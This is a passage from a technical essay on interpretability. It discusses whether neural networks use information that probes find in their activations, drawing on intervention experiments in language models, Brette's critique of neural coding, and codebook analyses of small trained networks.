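| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The model always answered "True" or "False", so it had not simply broken down.

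The title overstates the result. Removing the whole probe direction changes nearly a fifth of the answers, so the direction has a causal effect on them. But the model doesn't necessarily use the features that point the same way as a probe, because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is, and a feature that is rarely active can't contribute much.

Removing the 16 features high in both rankings shifts the probe's reading by only 5%, so they probably influence the answer mostly through other directions. Tiwari and colleagues' further conclusion, that these features account for two-thirds of the direction's effect, is therefore doubtful.

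By Harding's criterion, whether the model uses these features depends on the measure of quality. In a test on 800 statements, the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, and removing 16 features high in both rankings reduced its share of factually correct answers from 40.3% to 33.0%. The removal therefore made the model less accurate but better at following the instruction. Its answers depend on the features under either measure. The evidence comes from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

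### Where a model can read expertise and where it acts on it

In Okamoto and Sarti's *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), the property is how expert the model's conversation partner is, from high-school student to professor. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 28 dialogues about planning research, playing both speakers, who never stated their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti recorded activations at the last token before the model's next turn, at every fourth of its 80 layers. A linear probe was most accurate at layer 8, where it identified the partner's level 79% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. By layer 40 its accuracy was close to chance.

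To test for causal influence, they took pairs of dialogues that differed in the partner's expertise. They added the difference between the two activations at layer L to the activation in one dialogue, the target, and let the model continue. A probe at the last layer then gave its probability p for the level in the other dialogue, the source:

E(L) = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

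A value of 1 means the change carried through completely, and 0 means it had no effect. The average was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Expertise was therefore easiest to read at a layer where changing it had almost no effect on the last layer.

But E(L) measures the effect on another probe, not on what the model writes. From layer 40 on, probes could hardly detect expertise. Changes at later layers did replace about one in three of the five most likely next words. Okamoto and Sarti also calculated the divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the change, but omitted it because it was only about 10⁻⁸. If that figure is right, the change hardly affected the model's next word at any layer, and the high values of E(L) don't show that the model uses information about expertise when it writes.

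The result at layer 8 also covers only the last token. Later layers can still collect information about the partner from the other tokens in the conversation, which the intervention did not change. Changing the layer 8 activation at the last token may therefore have no effect even if the model uses layer 8 activations at other tokens.

### Chameleon and BAGEL

Chameleon and BAGEL are models that handle both text and images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether such models rely on something learned from images when they solve problems stated purely in words. They subtracted the average image representation from the average text representation, which gives an axis v of length 1, and removed each activation's component along it:

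h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the axis at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B reduced accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task that involves following directions on a grid, but raised it by 5.6 points on evaluating Boolean expressions. None of the 101 random directions tested matched the effect. In LLaMA-7B, a text-only model used for comparison, removing the same axis reduced accuracy on the grid task by only 2 points. A direction can matter a great deal to a network while making up very little of its activations; for example, this axis accounts for just 0.14% of the activations' squared length at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, after subtracting the layer's average.

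BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images, which share one language model. In the understanding path, a probe using only the text–image axis was 73% accurate, but removing the axis did not hurt the spatial tasks more than the control tasks. Removing the corresponding axis in the generation path hurt the spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than the control tasks.

BAGEL may still use the understanding path when it reasons about space. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from that path instead of one, scores fell by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 on control tasks, so the removal was too unselective to show whether it does. The positive result for the generation path is similarly unselective, because the same intervention also lowered BAGEL's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points. And since the axis separates text from images,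 its importance for spatial tasks does not by itself show which property of a spatial problem it carries.

### Measuring use in bits

None of these results is measured in bits. Karim and colleagues do define "used information" as the mutual information between the right answer and the model's answer, but mutual information only measures statistical association. The surplus plural features in Pythia-70m would carry a lot of information about the verb, because both vary with the subject, even though changing those features doesn't affect the verb.

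To measure causal influence, the researcher has to choose the activation independently of the input. Let h′ be an activation in which the researcher has set the part that carries Z to a value Z′, chosen by tossing a coin, and let Y be the output that results. The interventional mutual information is

I(Z′; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z′)

This is the mutual information between the output and the part of the activation that the researcher controls. The coin flip is independent of the sentence, so any dependence between Z′ and Y must come from the change to the activation. For the surplus features, this mutual information would be zero.

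Hao's experiment on BERT gives a rough example. Half the time the coin agrees with the sentence, the activation stays as it is, and 91% of the verbs match. The other half of the time the researcher flips the activation, and up to 85% of the verbs match the new number. The average is 88%. If errors are equally common for singular and plural, then

I(Z′; Y) = 1 − H(0.12) ≈ 0.47 bits

The ordinary mutual information between the subject's number and BERT's verb is 1 − H(0.09) ≈ 0.56 bits. So most of the information in the verb could have come through the few directions that Hao flipped.

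The researcher has to specify which part of the activation to change and what counts as the output. If the researcher replaces the whole row of activations at any layer with the row from another prompt, the model produces its output for that other prompt, so the result describes the model's behaviour and nothing about the layer. In the counterexample with scores (0, Z − 2), setting the activation by coin toss gives 0 bits if the output is the model's answer and 1 bit if it is the scores.

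### Activations that no input produces

All these experiments depend on the assumption that a network's response to an altered activation reveals something about how it normally works. Harding acknowledges that an intervention can push an activation far from its usual values and produce strange behaviour, and that the problem grows with the number of layers after the intervention.

Ravulapalli and Chadha made a large change of this kind. When a probe disagreed with Pythia-1.4B's answer, they added a vector pointing from the model's answer towards the probe's, half as long as the activation. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while random vectors of the same length corrected 21, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. But they note that this does not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

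Researchers can make smaller changes and check what else they affect. Tiwari and colleagues report that removing the features high in both rankings took away 5.7% of the activation's length. Removing the features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% but changed fewer answers, so the size of the change doesn't explain why the first removal changed more.

Another reply is to use only activations that the network produces by itself, for example by replacing the activation for "the key" with the one for "the keys". Harding points out that, except in simple cases, it is hard to find pairs of inputs that differ in only one property. Harding also notes that the method assumes the network has represented the second input correctly. Networks sometimes fail to do this, which is one of the main reasons for studying representations.

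### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues described a more specific problem in 2023. An intervention on a direction can change the output as expected even though the network doesn't use that direction for the property. A layer with two units is enough to show how:

- Unit A is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the downstream part ignores it.
- Unit B is 0 for every sentence. If it were positive, the downstream part would write a plural verb.

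The network uses neither unit to determine number. A researcher now picks the direction halfway between them, v = (1, 1)/√2. It looks promising, because a probe reading along v separates singular from plural perfectly. The researcher takes a singular sentence, whose activation is (−1, 0), and gives it the component along v of a plural sentence, whose activation is (1, 0). The components are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the change is √2 · v = (1, 1), and the result is

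(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Unit B is now on, and the network outputs a plural verb. The interventional mutual information for this direction could be a full bit, even though the verb doesn't depend on either unit in normal operation. Flipping the activation to the opposite side along v, as Hao did with BERT's directions, would give the same result here.

Comparing v with random directions would not reveal the illusion, because most random directions in a large layer would involve unit B only slightly. Harding's control condition would not reveal it either, because a probe can't learn anything from unit B, which has the same value for every input.

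Another check that works is to compare the altered activation with those that real inputs produce, since no sentence gives (0, 1). A second is to replace both units' values with those from the plural sentence. This gives (1, 0), which leaves unit B off and does not produce a plural verb. A third is to intervene on A and B separately. If neither has any effect alone but a mixture of the two does, the researcher has probably switched on a pathway that the network wasn't using. In a real layer, the two parts are hard to find because they can be any directions, not just single units.

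### Compensation by other components

Intervening on one copy of the information can have little visible effect if the network holds a second copy, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of such copies. In Emu3, another model trained on text and images, intervening on either of two separate groups of layers produced almost the same pattern of damage across tasks (correlation 0.97). In BAGEL, they removed the generation path's axis and then amplified 16 directions of the understanding path. Accuracy recovered by 6.9 points on spatial tasks and 5.1 on control tasks, so the second path could partly compensate, though not specifically for spatial reasoning.

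Removing all known copies of some information at once makes an unchanged output stronger evidence that the network doesn't use that information, but also makes it harder to avoid changing other properties.

Harding suggests measuring the effect before other components can respond. One can apply the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the output of each later layer and see where the prediction changes. But a change in these intermediate predictions may never affect the model's output word.

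## What makes a correspondence a code

Smoke carries information about fire, and people use that information when they smell smoke and leave the building, but few would call smoke a code for fire. Likewise, an activation could carry information about number, and the network could use that information, without the upstream and downstream parts of the network sharing anything like a code.

Neuroscientists have described neurons as encoding things since the early twentieth century. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argued that this language is often inappropriate and misleading. The journal published 27 commentaries on the article, and Brette replied to them in *Neural coding* (2019).

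The heart is a harder example to dismiss than smoke. Heart cells fire electrical spikes, as neurons do, and they fire faster when an animal runs, so an experimenter could estimate running speed from their firing rate. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, objected that this would not be a "reasonable coding analysis" because it uses the wrong variables. But they defined neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity, and Brette answered that this definition doesn't explain what is wrong with the heart example. Excluding the heart because its cells aren't neurons wouldn't help much, since the nerves that speed it up also fire faster during a run.

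### Brette's argument

Suppose a neuroscientist says that a neuron encodes the angle of a bar on a screen. Brette distinguishes three things this could mean, which Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, list as correspondence, representation and causality:

- **Correspondence:** the neuron's spike count varies with the angle in the experiment.
- **Representation:** the spike count stands for the angle within the animal's brain.
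- **Causal role:** the spike count affects what the rest of the brain does, and so helps to explain behaviour.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Coding experiments establish correspondences.
2. Explanations of perception and behaviour also need representation and a causal role, because they say that later parts of the brain read or decode the spikes.
3. A correspondence can hold without representation.
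4. It can also hold without the causal role that these explanations assign to it.
5. Coding experiments therefore don't support the explanations that researchers build on them.

Brette gives two reasons why correspondence is not enough for representation. One is that the correspondence often depends on details of the experiment that the spike count does not carry. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes for a vertical bar in dim light and also 20 for a tilted bar in bright light. The experimenter, who controls the lamp, can work out the angle from the count, but the rest of the brain can't if it receives only the count.

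The other reason is that a code conveys something only to a receiver who already knows what its signals stand for. Brette points out on his blog that the sender and receiver agree on a code, such as Morse, in advance. An animal has no access to bars and angles apart from its sensory signals, so it cannot draw up a table of what each signal stands for. It has to build its knowledge from relations between those signals and its own actions, and Brette thinks spike counts lack the structure to represent relations.

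His case against the causal role is that neurons affect each other in loops and the timing of each spike matters. Cells respond to individual spikes, while a firing rate is an average that the experimenter computes. He therefore thinks a chain from stimulus to encoder to decoder to behaviour does not accurately describe such a system.

A mistake in research on hearing supports the step from the first premise to the conclusion. Many mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by comparing their loudness at the two ears. For decades, neuroscientists believed that neurons in the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem, encode the difference in loudness, because the firing rates they recorded rose or fell steadily with it. In 2018 Franken and colleagues found that earlier experimenters had mistakenly recorded from interneurons and missed the principal neurons, which fire only briefly and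 send signals on to other areas. The recorded firing rates did correspond to the difference in loudness, but they came from the wrong cells to support the explanation.

### Sources, receivers and arbitrary pairings

Gallistel defended the use of information theory and took the essential elements to be a source, a signal and a receiver. On his account, perception is "world-brain communication". These three elements are too broad a definition of a code, because a fire, its smoke and a person's nose also supply them.

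Gallistel's example is an animal that navigates by the sun. To fly east (a compass course of 90°) when the sun is in the southeast (135°), it must keep the sun 45° to its right. Gallistel concludes that the brain must subtract one angle from the other, and so must encode both. Brette replies that the behavioural evidence shows only that the animal acts as if its brain subtracted angles, not how the brain produces the behaviour. Similarly, we can't tell from a correct verb in a language model's output how the model produced it.

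Brette accepts the communication model in a few cases. The eye turns light into electrical signals, and the optic nerve is a bottleneck through which those signals must pass, so questions about noise and redundancy make sense there. He denies that the model extends to cognition.

De Wit and colleagues agreed with much of Brette's complaint. They suggested asking what the brain might be able to decode from neural activity, instead of what the experimenter can. Brette answered that "decode" is still a metaphor here. A literal decoder turns a signal back into the kind of thing the original message was, and the brain doesn't turn its spikes back into angles.

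Merker's commentary, *Codes are for messages, not for neurons*, offers the most useful definition. As Brette quotes the definition, a code is a rule-governed correspondence between two domains in which the pairings are arbitrary, meaning that "alternative assignments would work". Merker's example is the genetic code, which pairs triplets of chemical letters with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In the cell, small adaptor molecules make these pairings, each matching a triplet at one end and carrying an amino acid at the other. If someone swapped the amino acids on two kinds of adaptor and rewrote every gene to match, the cell would make the same proteins. Some alternative assignments occur in nature. The triplet UGA normally ends a protein, but in human mitochondria it stands for the amino acid tryptophan.

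Brette accepts that neuroscientists may misuse the word "code", but he is more concerned about the conclusions people draw after using it.

The genetic code also weakens Brette's answer to de Wit and colleagues. The machinery that reads a gene builds a protein rather than recovering an original message, yet biologists speak of a code without confusion. Brette may be right that "decode" is the wrong word for what brains do, but that doesn't show that brains have no readers.

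Two other commentators, Mirski and Bickhard, argued that a code needs an interpreter who already knows both sides of the pairing, so explaining the mind by codes leads to an infinite regress of interpreters. The adaptor molecules are a counterexample, because they work without any knowledge of genes or proteins. Barack and Jaegle describe how such a regress can end in the brain as well, by dividing a psychological ability into simpler and simpler functions until the parts at the bottom need no psychology. This doesn't explain how neural activity comes to mean something to an animal, which is what Brette most wants to know. A definition of a code can leave that question to a theory of representation.

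### The dispute about causes

Barack and Jaegle criticize Brette's causal claims. Brette had argued that only the whole organism has a function, and that one can't assign encoding or decoding to its parts. They answer that biologists assign functions to parts all the time. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even though the goals these functions serve may be the organism's. They seem to be right about this, and Brette's reply concedes that components have a role in the system.

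They also argue that a system can contain loops even when there is a chain between each pair of its elements, and that engineers routinely approximate continuous, looping systems with sequences of simple steps. Brette objects that neuroscientists usually apply the word "code" to a neuron and something in the outside world, not to a pair of neurons. He adds that understanding each pair may not reveal how the whole works. For example, three gears that all touch each other cannot turn, although any two of them would turn together.

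His other example concerns interventions. Twelve employees share a car park with ten spaces. People who arrive early find a space, and anyone who decides to arrive earlier will find one too. Both observation and intervention show that arrival time determines who gets to park. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but if they did, two people would still have no space.

The claim about a single employee is true, but the boss wrongly extended it to all twelve at once. Someone who changes one activation at a time risks making the same mistake, and can reduce that risk by changing several together. The car park example therefore supports using more kinds of intervention, and is only a weak argument against intervening.

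### Three conditions for a code

These exchanges suggest three conditions that an activation must meet before one can say that a network uses it as a code for a property:

1. **Codebook.** The same pairing between values of the property and states of the activation holds across the contexts that the claim covers.
2. **Reader.** Some component downstream takes the activation as input and relies on this pairing in its response.
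3. **Alternatives.** A different pairing would serve equally well, provided that the upstream part and the reader both changed to suit it.

| Pairing | Codebook | Reader | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and fire | Mostly stable | People, smoke detectors | None |
| Heart rate and running speed | Unstable, since fear also raises the heart rate | None that relies on it as a sign of speed | None |
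| Morse signals and letters | Stable | The receiving operator | Many |
| Triplets and amino acids | Nearly universal | Adaptor molecules | Many |

The third condition excludes smoke, because chemistry determines what a fire gives off. It also excludes heart rate, because a heart that slowed down during a run would indicate speed just as well but couldn't supply the muscles with enough oxygen.

A strict reading of "equally well" may exclude the genetic code too. Similar triplets often stand for chemically similar amino acids, which limits the damage from copying errors, and most random reassignments would lose this advantage. Merker requires only that the alternatives would work, which is a safer criterion for biology, although artificial networks can meet the stricter one.

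The codebook condition must allow for some dependence on context, because neurons in the primary visual cortex, for example, respond to the same image differently depending on the animal's task. Gilbert and Li argued in 2013 that this causes no confusion, because the higher areas that set the task also interpret the result. Brette asks what happens if several higher areas send conflicting instructions. A codebook can contain entries such as "20 spikes in dim light means vertical", but then the reader must also receive information about the light.

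Many sensory neurons also adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays constant. Neuroscientists have described adaptation as a way to transmit more information. Brette replies that it transmits more only to a receiver who knows how the code has changed, and that neuroscientists would have to show that the animal compensates for the change.

If a codebook could have a separate entry for every prompt, any set of distinct activations would have one, so requiring a codebook would be an empty condition. A useful codebook has to be far shorter than a list of cases and give the right pairing for cases that were not used to write it.

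### Rewriting a layer without changing the network

Inside a network, the third condition turns out to be very easy to meet. Take a layer that computes an activation h = Ux from its input x, followed by a layer that computes Wh. Choose any matrix A that has an inverse, then replace U with AU and W with WA⁻¹. The activation becomes Ah, and the next layer computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

Every output stays the same for every input, although the activations have changed.

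For example, suppose h is (3, 0) for a plural subject and (0, 2) for a singular one, and the next layer scores the verb "are" with the weights (1, −1). The scores are 3 and −2. If A adds the second number to the first, the activations become (3, 0) and (2, 2). The new weights, WA⁻¹, are (1, −2), and the scores are still 3 and −2.

Most layers also contain a nonlinear step, and this restricts A. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If z is the vector before this step, the activation is h = ReLU(z), and the rewriting works only if

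ReLU(Az) = A ReLU(z)

for every z. The matrix from the example fails. Let z be (3, −2) for plural and (−3, 2) for singular, which gives the same two activations as before. Applying A first changes these vectors to (1, −2) and (−1, 2), and ReLU then gives (1, 0) and (0, 2). With the weights (1, −2), the scores are 1 and −4 instead of 3 and −2.

The matrices that do work are those that reorder the units, multiply each unit by a positive number, or do both. A short argument shows that there are no others:

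- If z has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, the equation says that a column of A is unchanged by ReLU. So A has no negative entries.
- Suppose a row of A has two positive entries, a and b. Let z be 1/a in the first of these places, −1/b in the second, and zero elsewhere. On the left of the equation, this row gives 1 − 1 = 0. On the right, ReLU has already removed the negative number, and the row gives 1. So no row has two positive entries.
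- Since A has an inverse, each row and each column must have exactly one positive entry. Such a matrix only reorders and rescales.

That still leaves many alternatives. A layer of 768 ReLU units can be ordered in 768! ways, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁴, before any rescaling. The vectors that pass between the layers of a transformer allow more than reordering. In models that normalize a vector by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, A can be any rotation, as long as every component that writes to or reads from the vector changes to match.

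The argument does not depend on what the network has learned, so it holds even for a network with random weights. It also holds for a unit that the next layer multiplies by zero, because a weight of zero stays zero after reordering or rescaling. The surplus plural features in Pythia-70m would therefore meet the condition as easily as the features that affect the verb. The condition rules out almost nothing within a hidden layer, although it does exclude smoke and heartbeats.

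One might object that this is a weaker kind of arbitrariness than Merker had in mind, because a linear change keeps points on a line in line. If a layer places the activations for "one", "two" and "three" in a row, they stay in a row after any rewriting by a matrix, and a scrambled order might need a different kind of reader. This is a good objection for properties with many values, where the individual states are arbitrary but some relations between them may not be. It does not apply to singular and plural, since two points have no order to scramble.

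The alternatives are also equivalent only for the finished network. Further training could treat them differently, for instance if it penalizes large weights.

The codebook and reader conditions must therefore exclude most of the correspondences that are not codes. The earlier unit that responded only to the second noun fails the codebook condition, because its pairing with the subject's number does not hold in ordinary prose. Pythia-70m's surplus features may have a stable codebook, but they have no reader for verb agreement.

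Swapping the activations of two units while keeping the weights fixed can show whether something downstream relies on those units. In the example with weights (1, −1), the swap turns the plural activation (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the score for "are" falls from 3 to −3. If both weights were zero, the swap would have no effect. Showing that something downstream relies on the units for grammatical number, across contexts, takes more careful experiments.

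### Brette's objections and open weights

Brette wrote about brains, where nobody can record from every cell or alter each connection at will. Researchers who have a network's weights can do both, which weakens several of his objections.

His complaint that firing rates are averages without causal power doesn't apply to individual activations, because the next layer multiplies the same numbers that the researcher records. It still applies to quantities that the researcher constructs, such as an activation averaged over a thousand prompts. Researchers can also avoid the mix-up in the lateral superior olive, because the weights show where each unit's output goes. But the weights don't directly show which property the receiving component responds to.

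The objection about loops is much weaker within a single forward pass. Brette calls the picture behind neural coding a "bureaucratic model of the brain", in which each official reads a form, applies some rules, fills in another form and passes it on. Reading a form doesn't change it, and the timing doesn't matter. He meant this as a criticism, and it may be a fair one for brains, but the model describes a transformer almost literally. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and its activations stay the same however many components read them.

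He also asks how a changing code could stay matched to its decoder when the decoder has no independent access to the signals. In a neural network, training matches the upstream and downstream parts to each other, and their weights are fixed once training ends.

Loops return when a model writes a longer text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. They matter more when the model acts in an environment. Santoro and colleagues (2019), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, call coding an insufficient guide for building systems that learn to pursue goals in a changing world. According to Brette, they argue that an agent's actions help to determine what it encounters, so there is no fixed set of stimuli to encode. They also observe that the richest insights in AI had come from the study of control, optimization and learning. Their advice is about how to build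 systems, and a system built without codes in mind could still develop some during training. But their argument does mean that a codebook found on a fixed list of prompts may not cover what an agent encounters in use.

Access to the weights does little to answer two of his other points. The researcher applies the label "plural" to the activations, as the neuroscientist applied "angle", and the network may group its inputs differently. A unit that separates "key" from "keys" could be tracking the letter "s". The pairing may also depend on conditions that the researcher held constant without noticing, like the lamp in the experiment with the bar. The researcher can't identify those conditions by reading the weights, and has to vary the sentences and check whether the codebook still holds.

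## Testing for codes inside trained networks

Claims about codes are easiest to test in a network small enough for a researcher to write down the whole codebook. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied one in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Their network takes in 100 numbers, passes them through a layer of 50 ReLU units, and outputs 100 numbers. Each output should equal the matching input if that input is positive, and zero otherwise. On average, only two of the 100 inputs are nonzero at a time.

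A network with 50 units can handle half of its 100 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest, and the network learned to do this when training minimized the squared error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. For example, an error of 1 on half of the 100 outputs gives a lower sum of squares than an error of 0.8 on all of them (50 versus 64), but a higher sum of fourth powers (50 versus 41). Trained this way, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, so inputs had to share units.

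### A codebook with 100 entries

Each input has a weight to each of the 50 units. A few of these weights are large, around 0.34, and the rest are slightly negative, around −0.02. The units with large weights make up the input's codeword. Every codeword contains five to seven units, and every unit belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

To test whether the output layer relies on these codewords, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations one input produces on its codeword and moved them to the units of another input's codeword. They did this for every pair of codewords of equal length. The largest output was always the one for the second input, so which output is largest depends on which units are active and hardly at all on their exact values.

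They also compared the output layer, or decoder, with the pseudoinverse of the encoder, which they computed from the encoder's weights alone. The encoder turns 100 numbers into 50, so many inputs give the same result and no matrix can always recover the right one. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest of these inputs. The trained decoder is almost the same matrix, up to a scaling factor. The cosine similarity of the two matrices, flattened into vectors, is 0.996, where 1 would mean that they are proportional. Replacing the decoder with the scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

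This is evidence that the decoder is matched to the encoder, because the pseudoinverse is computed from the encoder and takes only a single scale from the decoder. If the decoder relied on some other pairing, the pseudoinverse would not resemble it, and the network would fail after the replacement.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then reduced the whole network to its list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for units in the codeword, one for units outside it, and the decoder's scale. They also tried codewords that the network had not learned.

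| Encoder | Decoder | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 1.00 |
| Trained | Pseudoinverse, swapped in afterwards | 1.15 |
| Trained with a pseudoinverse decoder from the start | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Learned codewords, two weights | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords, two weights | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, two weights | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
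| Handles half of the inputs only | – | about 28 |

The second and third rows show how closely the two layers had adapted to each other. Using a pseudoinverse decoder worsens performance by 15% when the encoder was trained with a different decoder, but by only 5% when the encoder can adapt to the pseudoinverse.

The designed codewords overlap in a different pattern from the learned ones, so they are a stronger test than reordering the units of whether alternative pairings would work. The best designed codewords do as well as the learned ones. Random codewords do worse because some pairs share too many units, so one active input leaks into the other's output. The trained network also limits this leakage by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of the correct value.

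The description is still incomplete because the large weights vary from unit to unit, and making them equal raises the loss. Units that belong to more codewords have lower weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. However, the best-fitting weights vary nearly as much in a designed code where every unit belongs to the same number of codewords.

### Codes read off the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for codes in the signs of a network's weights. They trained small networks on logical formulas, for example one that is true if inputs 3 and 11 are both on, or inputs 9 and 13, and so on for eight pairs. In that network, inputs 3 and 11 have positive weights to the same six units, and each of these units computes roughly

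ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b)

If b is 1, the result is positive only when both inputs are on. The six units are the code for this pair. Inputs 3 and 4, which don't belong together, share only two units, so switching on both gives a much weaker signal.

A simple count predicts when such codes run out of room. Take a network with j units and ℓ inputs, and a formula made of k clauses, each of which requires four inputs to be on. About half of the units push the output towards "true", and about half of the weights into those units are positive, which makes jℓ/4 positive weights. A clause uses four of them on each unit of its code, so the average clause can have a code of

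jℓ / 16k

units. With 32 inputs, this falls to two when there are as many clauses as units. Networks with 16, 32 and 64 units all began to make errors at about that point. This is good evidence that they depend on codes of this form.

Adler and colleagues also used extracted codes to predict the input. They trained networks to detect whether a string of 128 binary digits contains four ones in a row. For each starting position, the code consists of the units that push the output towards "yes" and have positive weights to all four digits. In the network they describe in detail, a code has 12.8 units on average, and two overlapping codes typically share only a few. They infer that a run starts at a position if every unit in that position's code exceeds a threshold computed from the unit's weights.

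Over 50 networks, the codes gave the exact set of runs for 82.6% of test strings. About half of the strings contain no run, so a rule that always output "none" would be right for about half. The codes falsely detected a run in 6.8% of the strings without one. If exactly half of the strings contained a run, the codes gave the exact set for about 72% of those. The codes failed to detect any run in 7.7% of the strings that had one, compared with 1.7% for the networks. Much of this gap may arise because the decoding rule leaves out the networks' units that push the output towards "no".

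The networks were never trained to output where a run starts. Their single output adds up evidence from all positions, so they don't need to distinguish a run at position 35 from one at position 88. The output therefore reads the codes for individual positions only to detect whether there is a run, and only the rule that Adler and colleagues wrote reads the position itself. In the network with 100 codewords, by contrast, each codeword has its own output.

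### Labels from an encoder and a decoder

Hayashi (2026), in *Lost and Found in Translation*, proposes a measure of how well a reader and a writer match. The measure applies to variational autoencoders. In these networks, an encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a short vector with some random noise, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that vector. Researchers often divide the space of these vectors into regions and treat each region as a symbol.

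Hayashi defines two code maps, each of which gives any vector z a label from 1 to K. In the experiments, they work like this:

- The encoder's map sorts the vectors that the encoder produces into K clusters, and labels z with the cluster it most likely came from.
- The decoder's map runs the decoder on z and on the centre of each cluster, and labels z with the centre whose output is most similar.

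If Z is a vector drawn at random from those the encoder produces, then codebook agreement and the effective code rate are

A = Pr[c_enc(Z) = c_dec(Z)]

R = I(c_enc(Z); c_dec(Z))

Neither mutual information nor agreement is enough alone. Suppose there are two equally common labels and the decoder's map always gives the opposite label to the encoder's. The mutual information is one bit, but the agreement is zero. If both maps assign the same single label to every vector, the agreement is 1 but the mutual information is zero. Hayashi proves that for any number of labels above one, two pairs of maps can have the same mutual information and use every label equally often, yet the maps in one pair always agree and those in the other never do.

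In one small autoencoder, agreement rose from 0.245 early in training to 0.980 at the end. In another, which Hayashi trained on points from two interlocking crescents, agreement was 0.994 for the average vector of each input but only 0.522 after adding the encoder's usual noise, which is barely better than chance with two labels. The lower figure is the relevant one because the decoder receives the noisy vectors in training.

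Hayashi warns that these figures mean almost nothing without the code maps that produced them, because the researcher chooses the maps. The method also needs a decoder that outputs the same kind of thing the encoder takes as input, so it cannot be applied to a layer of BERT. Hayashi leaves the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders to future work.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

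For language models, the best-known candidate for a codebook is the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give one formal version of it. An activation encodes a set of concepts C₁ to Cₙ, each concept has a fixed vector, and the activation is their sum:

h = emb(C₁) + emb(C₂) + … + emb(Cₙ)

If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the vector for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). The codebook is the list of word vectors, and the rule for combining them is addition.

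A model of language needs many more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Superposition is the proposal that the vectors overlap. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their vectors point 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A reader can measure each concept by taking the dot product of the activation and that concept's vector. If only the first concept is present, the results are 1, −½ and −½. If the first two are present, they are ½, ½ and −1. In both cases, a reader that ignores negative results finds the right concepts. But if all three are present, the vectors cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore lets a network represent more concepts than it has dimensions only if few of them occur at once.

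*From superposition to sparse codes*, by Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), argues that one can recover the concepts from a network's activations if only a few are active at once. The argument uses results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, which show that one can reconstruct a long list of mostly zeros from a much shorter list of weighted sums of its entries. The paper also gives an example from an image-recognition network, where the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to approximately the activations for a picture of both. This illustrates the addition rule, but it doesn't show that the network's later layers rely on it.

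Some features don't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each feature has one direction and the activation's component along it says how much of the feature is present. Engels and colleagues found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Adler and colleagues mention small networks that learned to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock, by a form of discrete Fourier transform, which also amounts to placing numbers on circles. Day k then has the position

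(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

"Two days later" is a rotation by the same angle from any starting day, and no single direction separates Monday from all the other days while keeping them in the right order. Zhang and McCoy's formula still permits this because it lets each day have any vector. But a codebook with seven unrelated entries would leave out the regularity that a model could use to find the day two days after Friday.

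### Filler-role structure

Word order is a harder problem for the hypothesis. Addition gives the same result in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. The codebook could have separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but then it would need an entry for every combination of word and position.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), tests an older proposal by Paul Smolensky, one of its co-authors. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. One combines the two by multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a table of numbers, and then adds up the tables:

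h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W and b turn the table into an activation of the right length. To see how this preserves order, let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb. The two sentences become

| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

A reader can find the subject by taking the first column.

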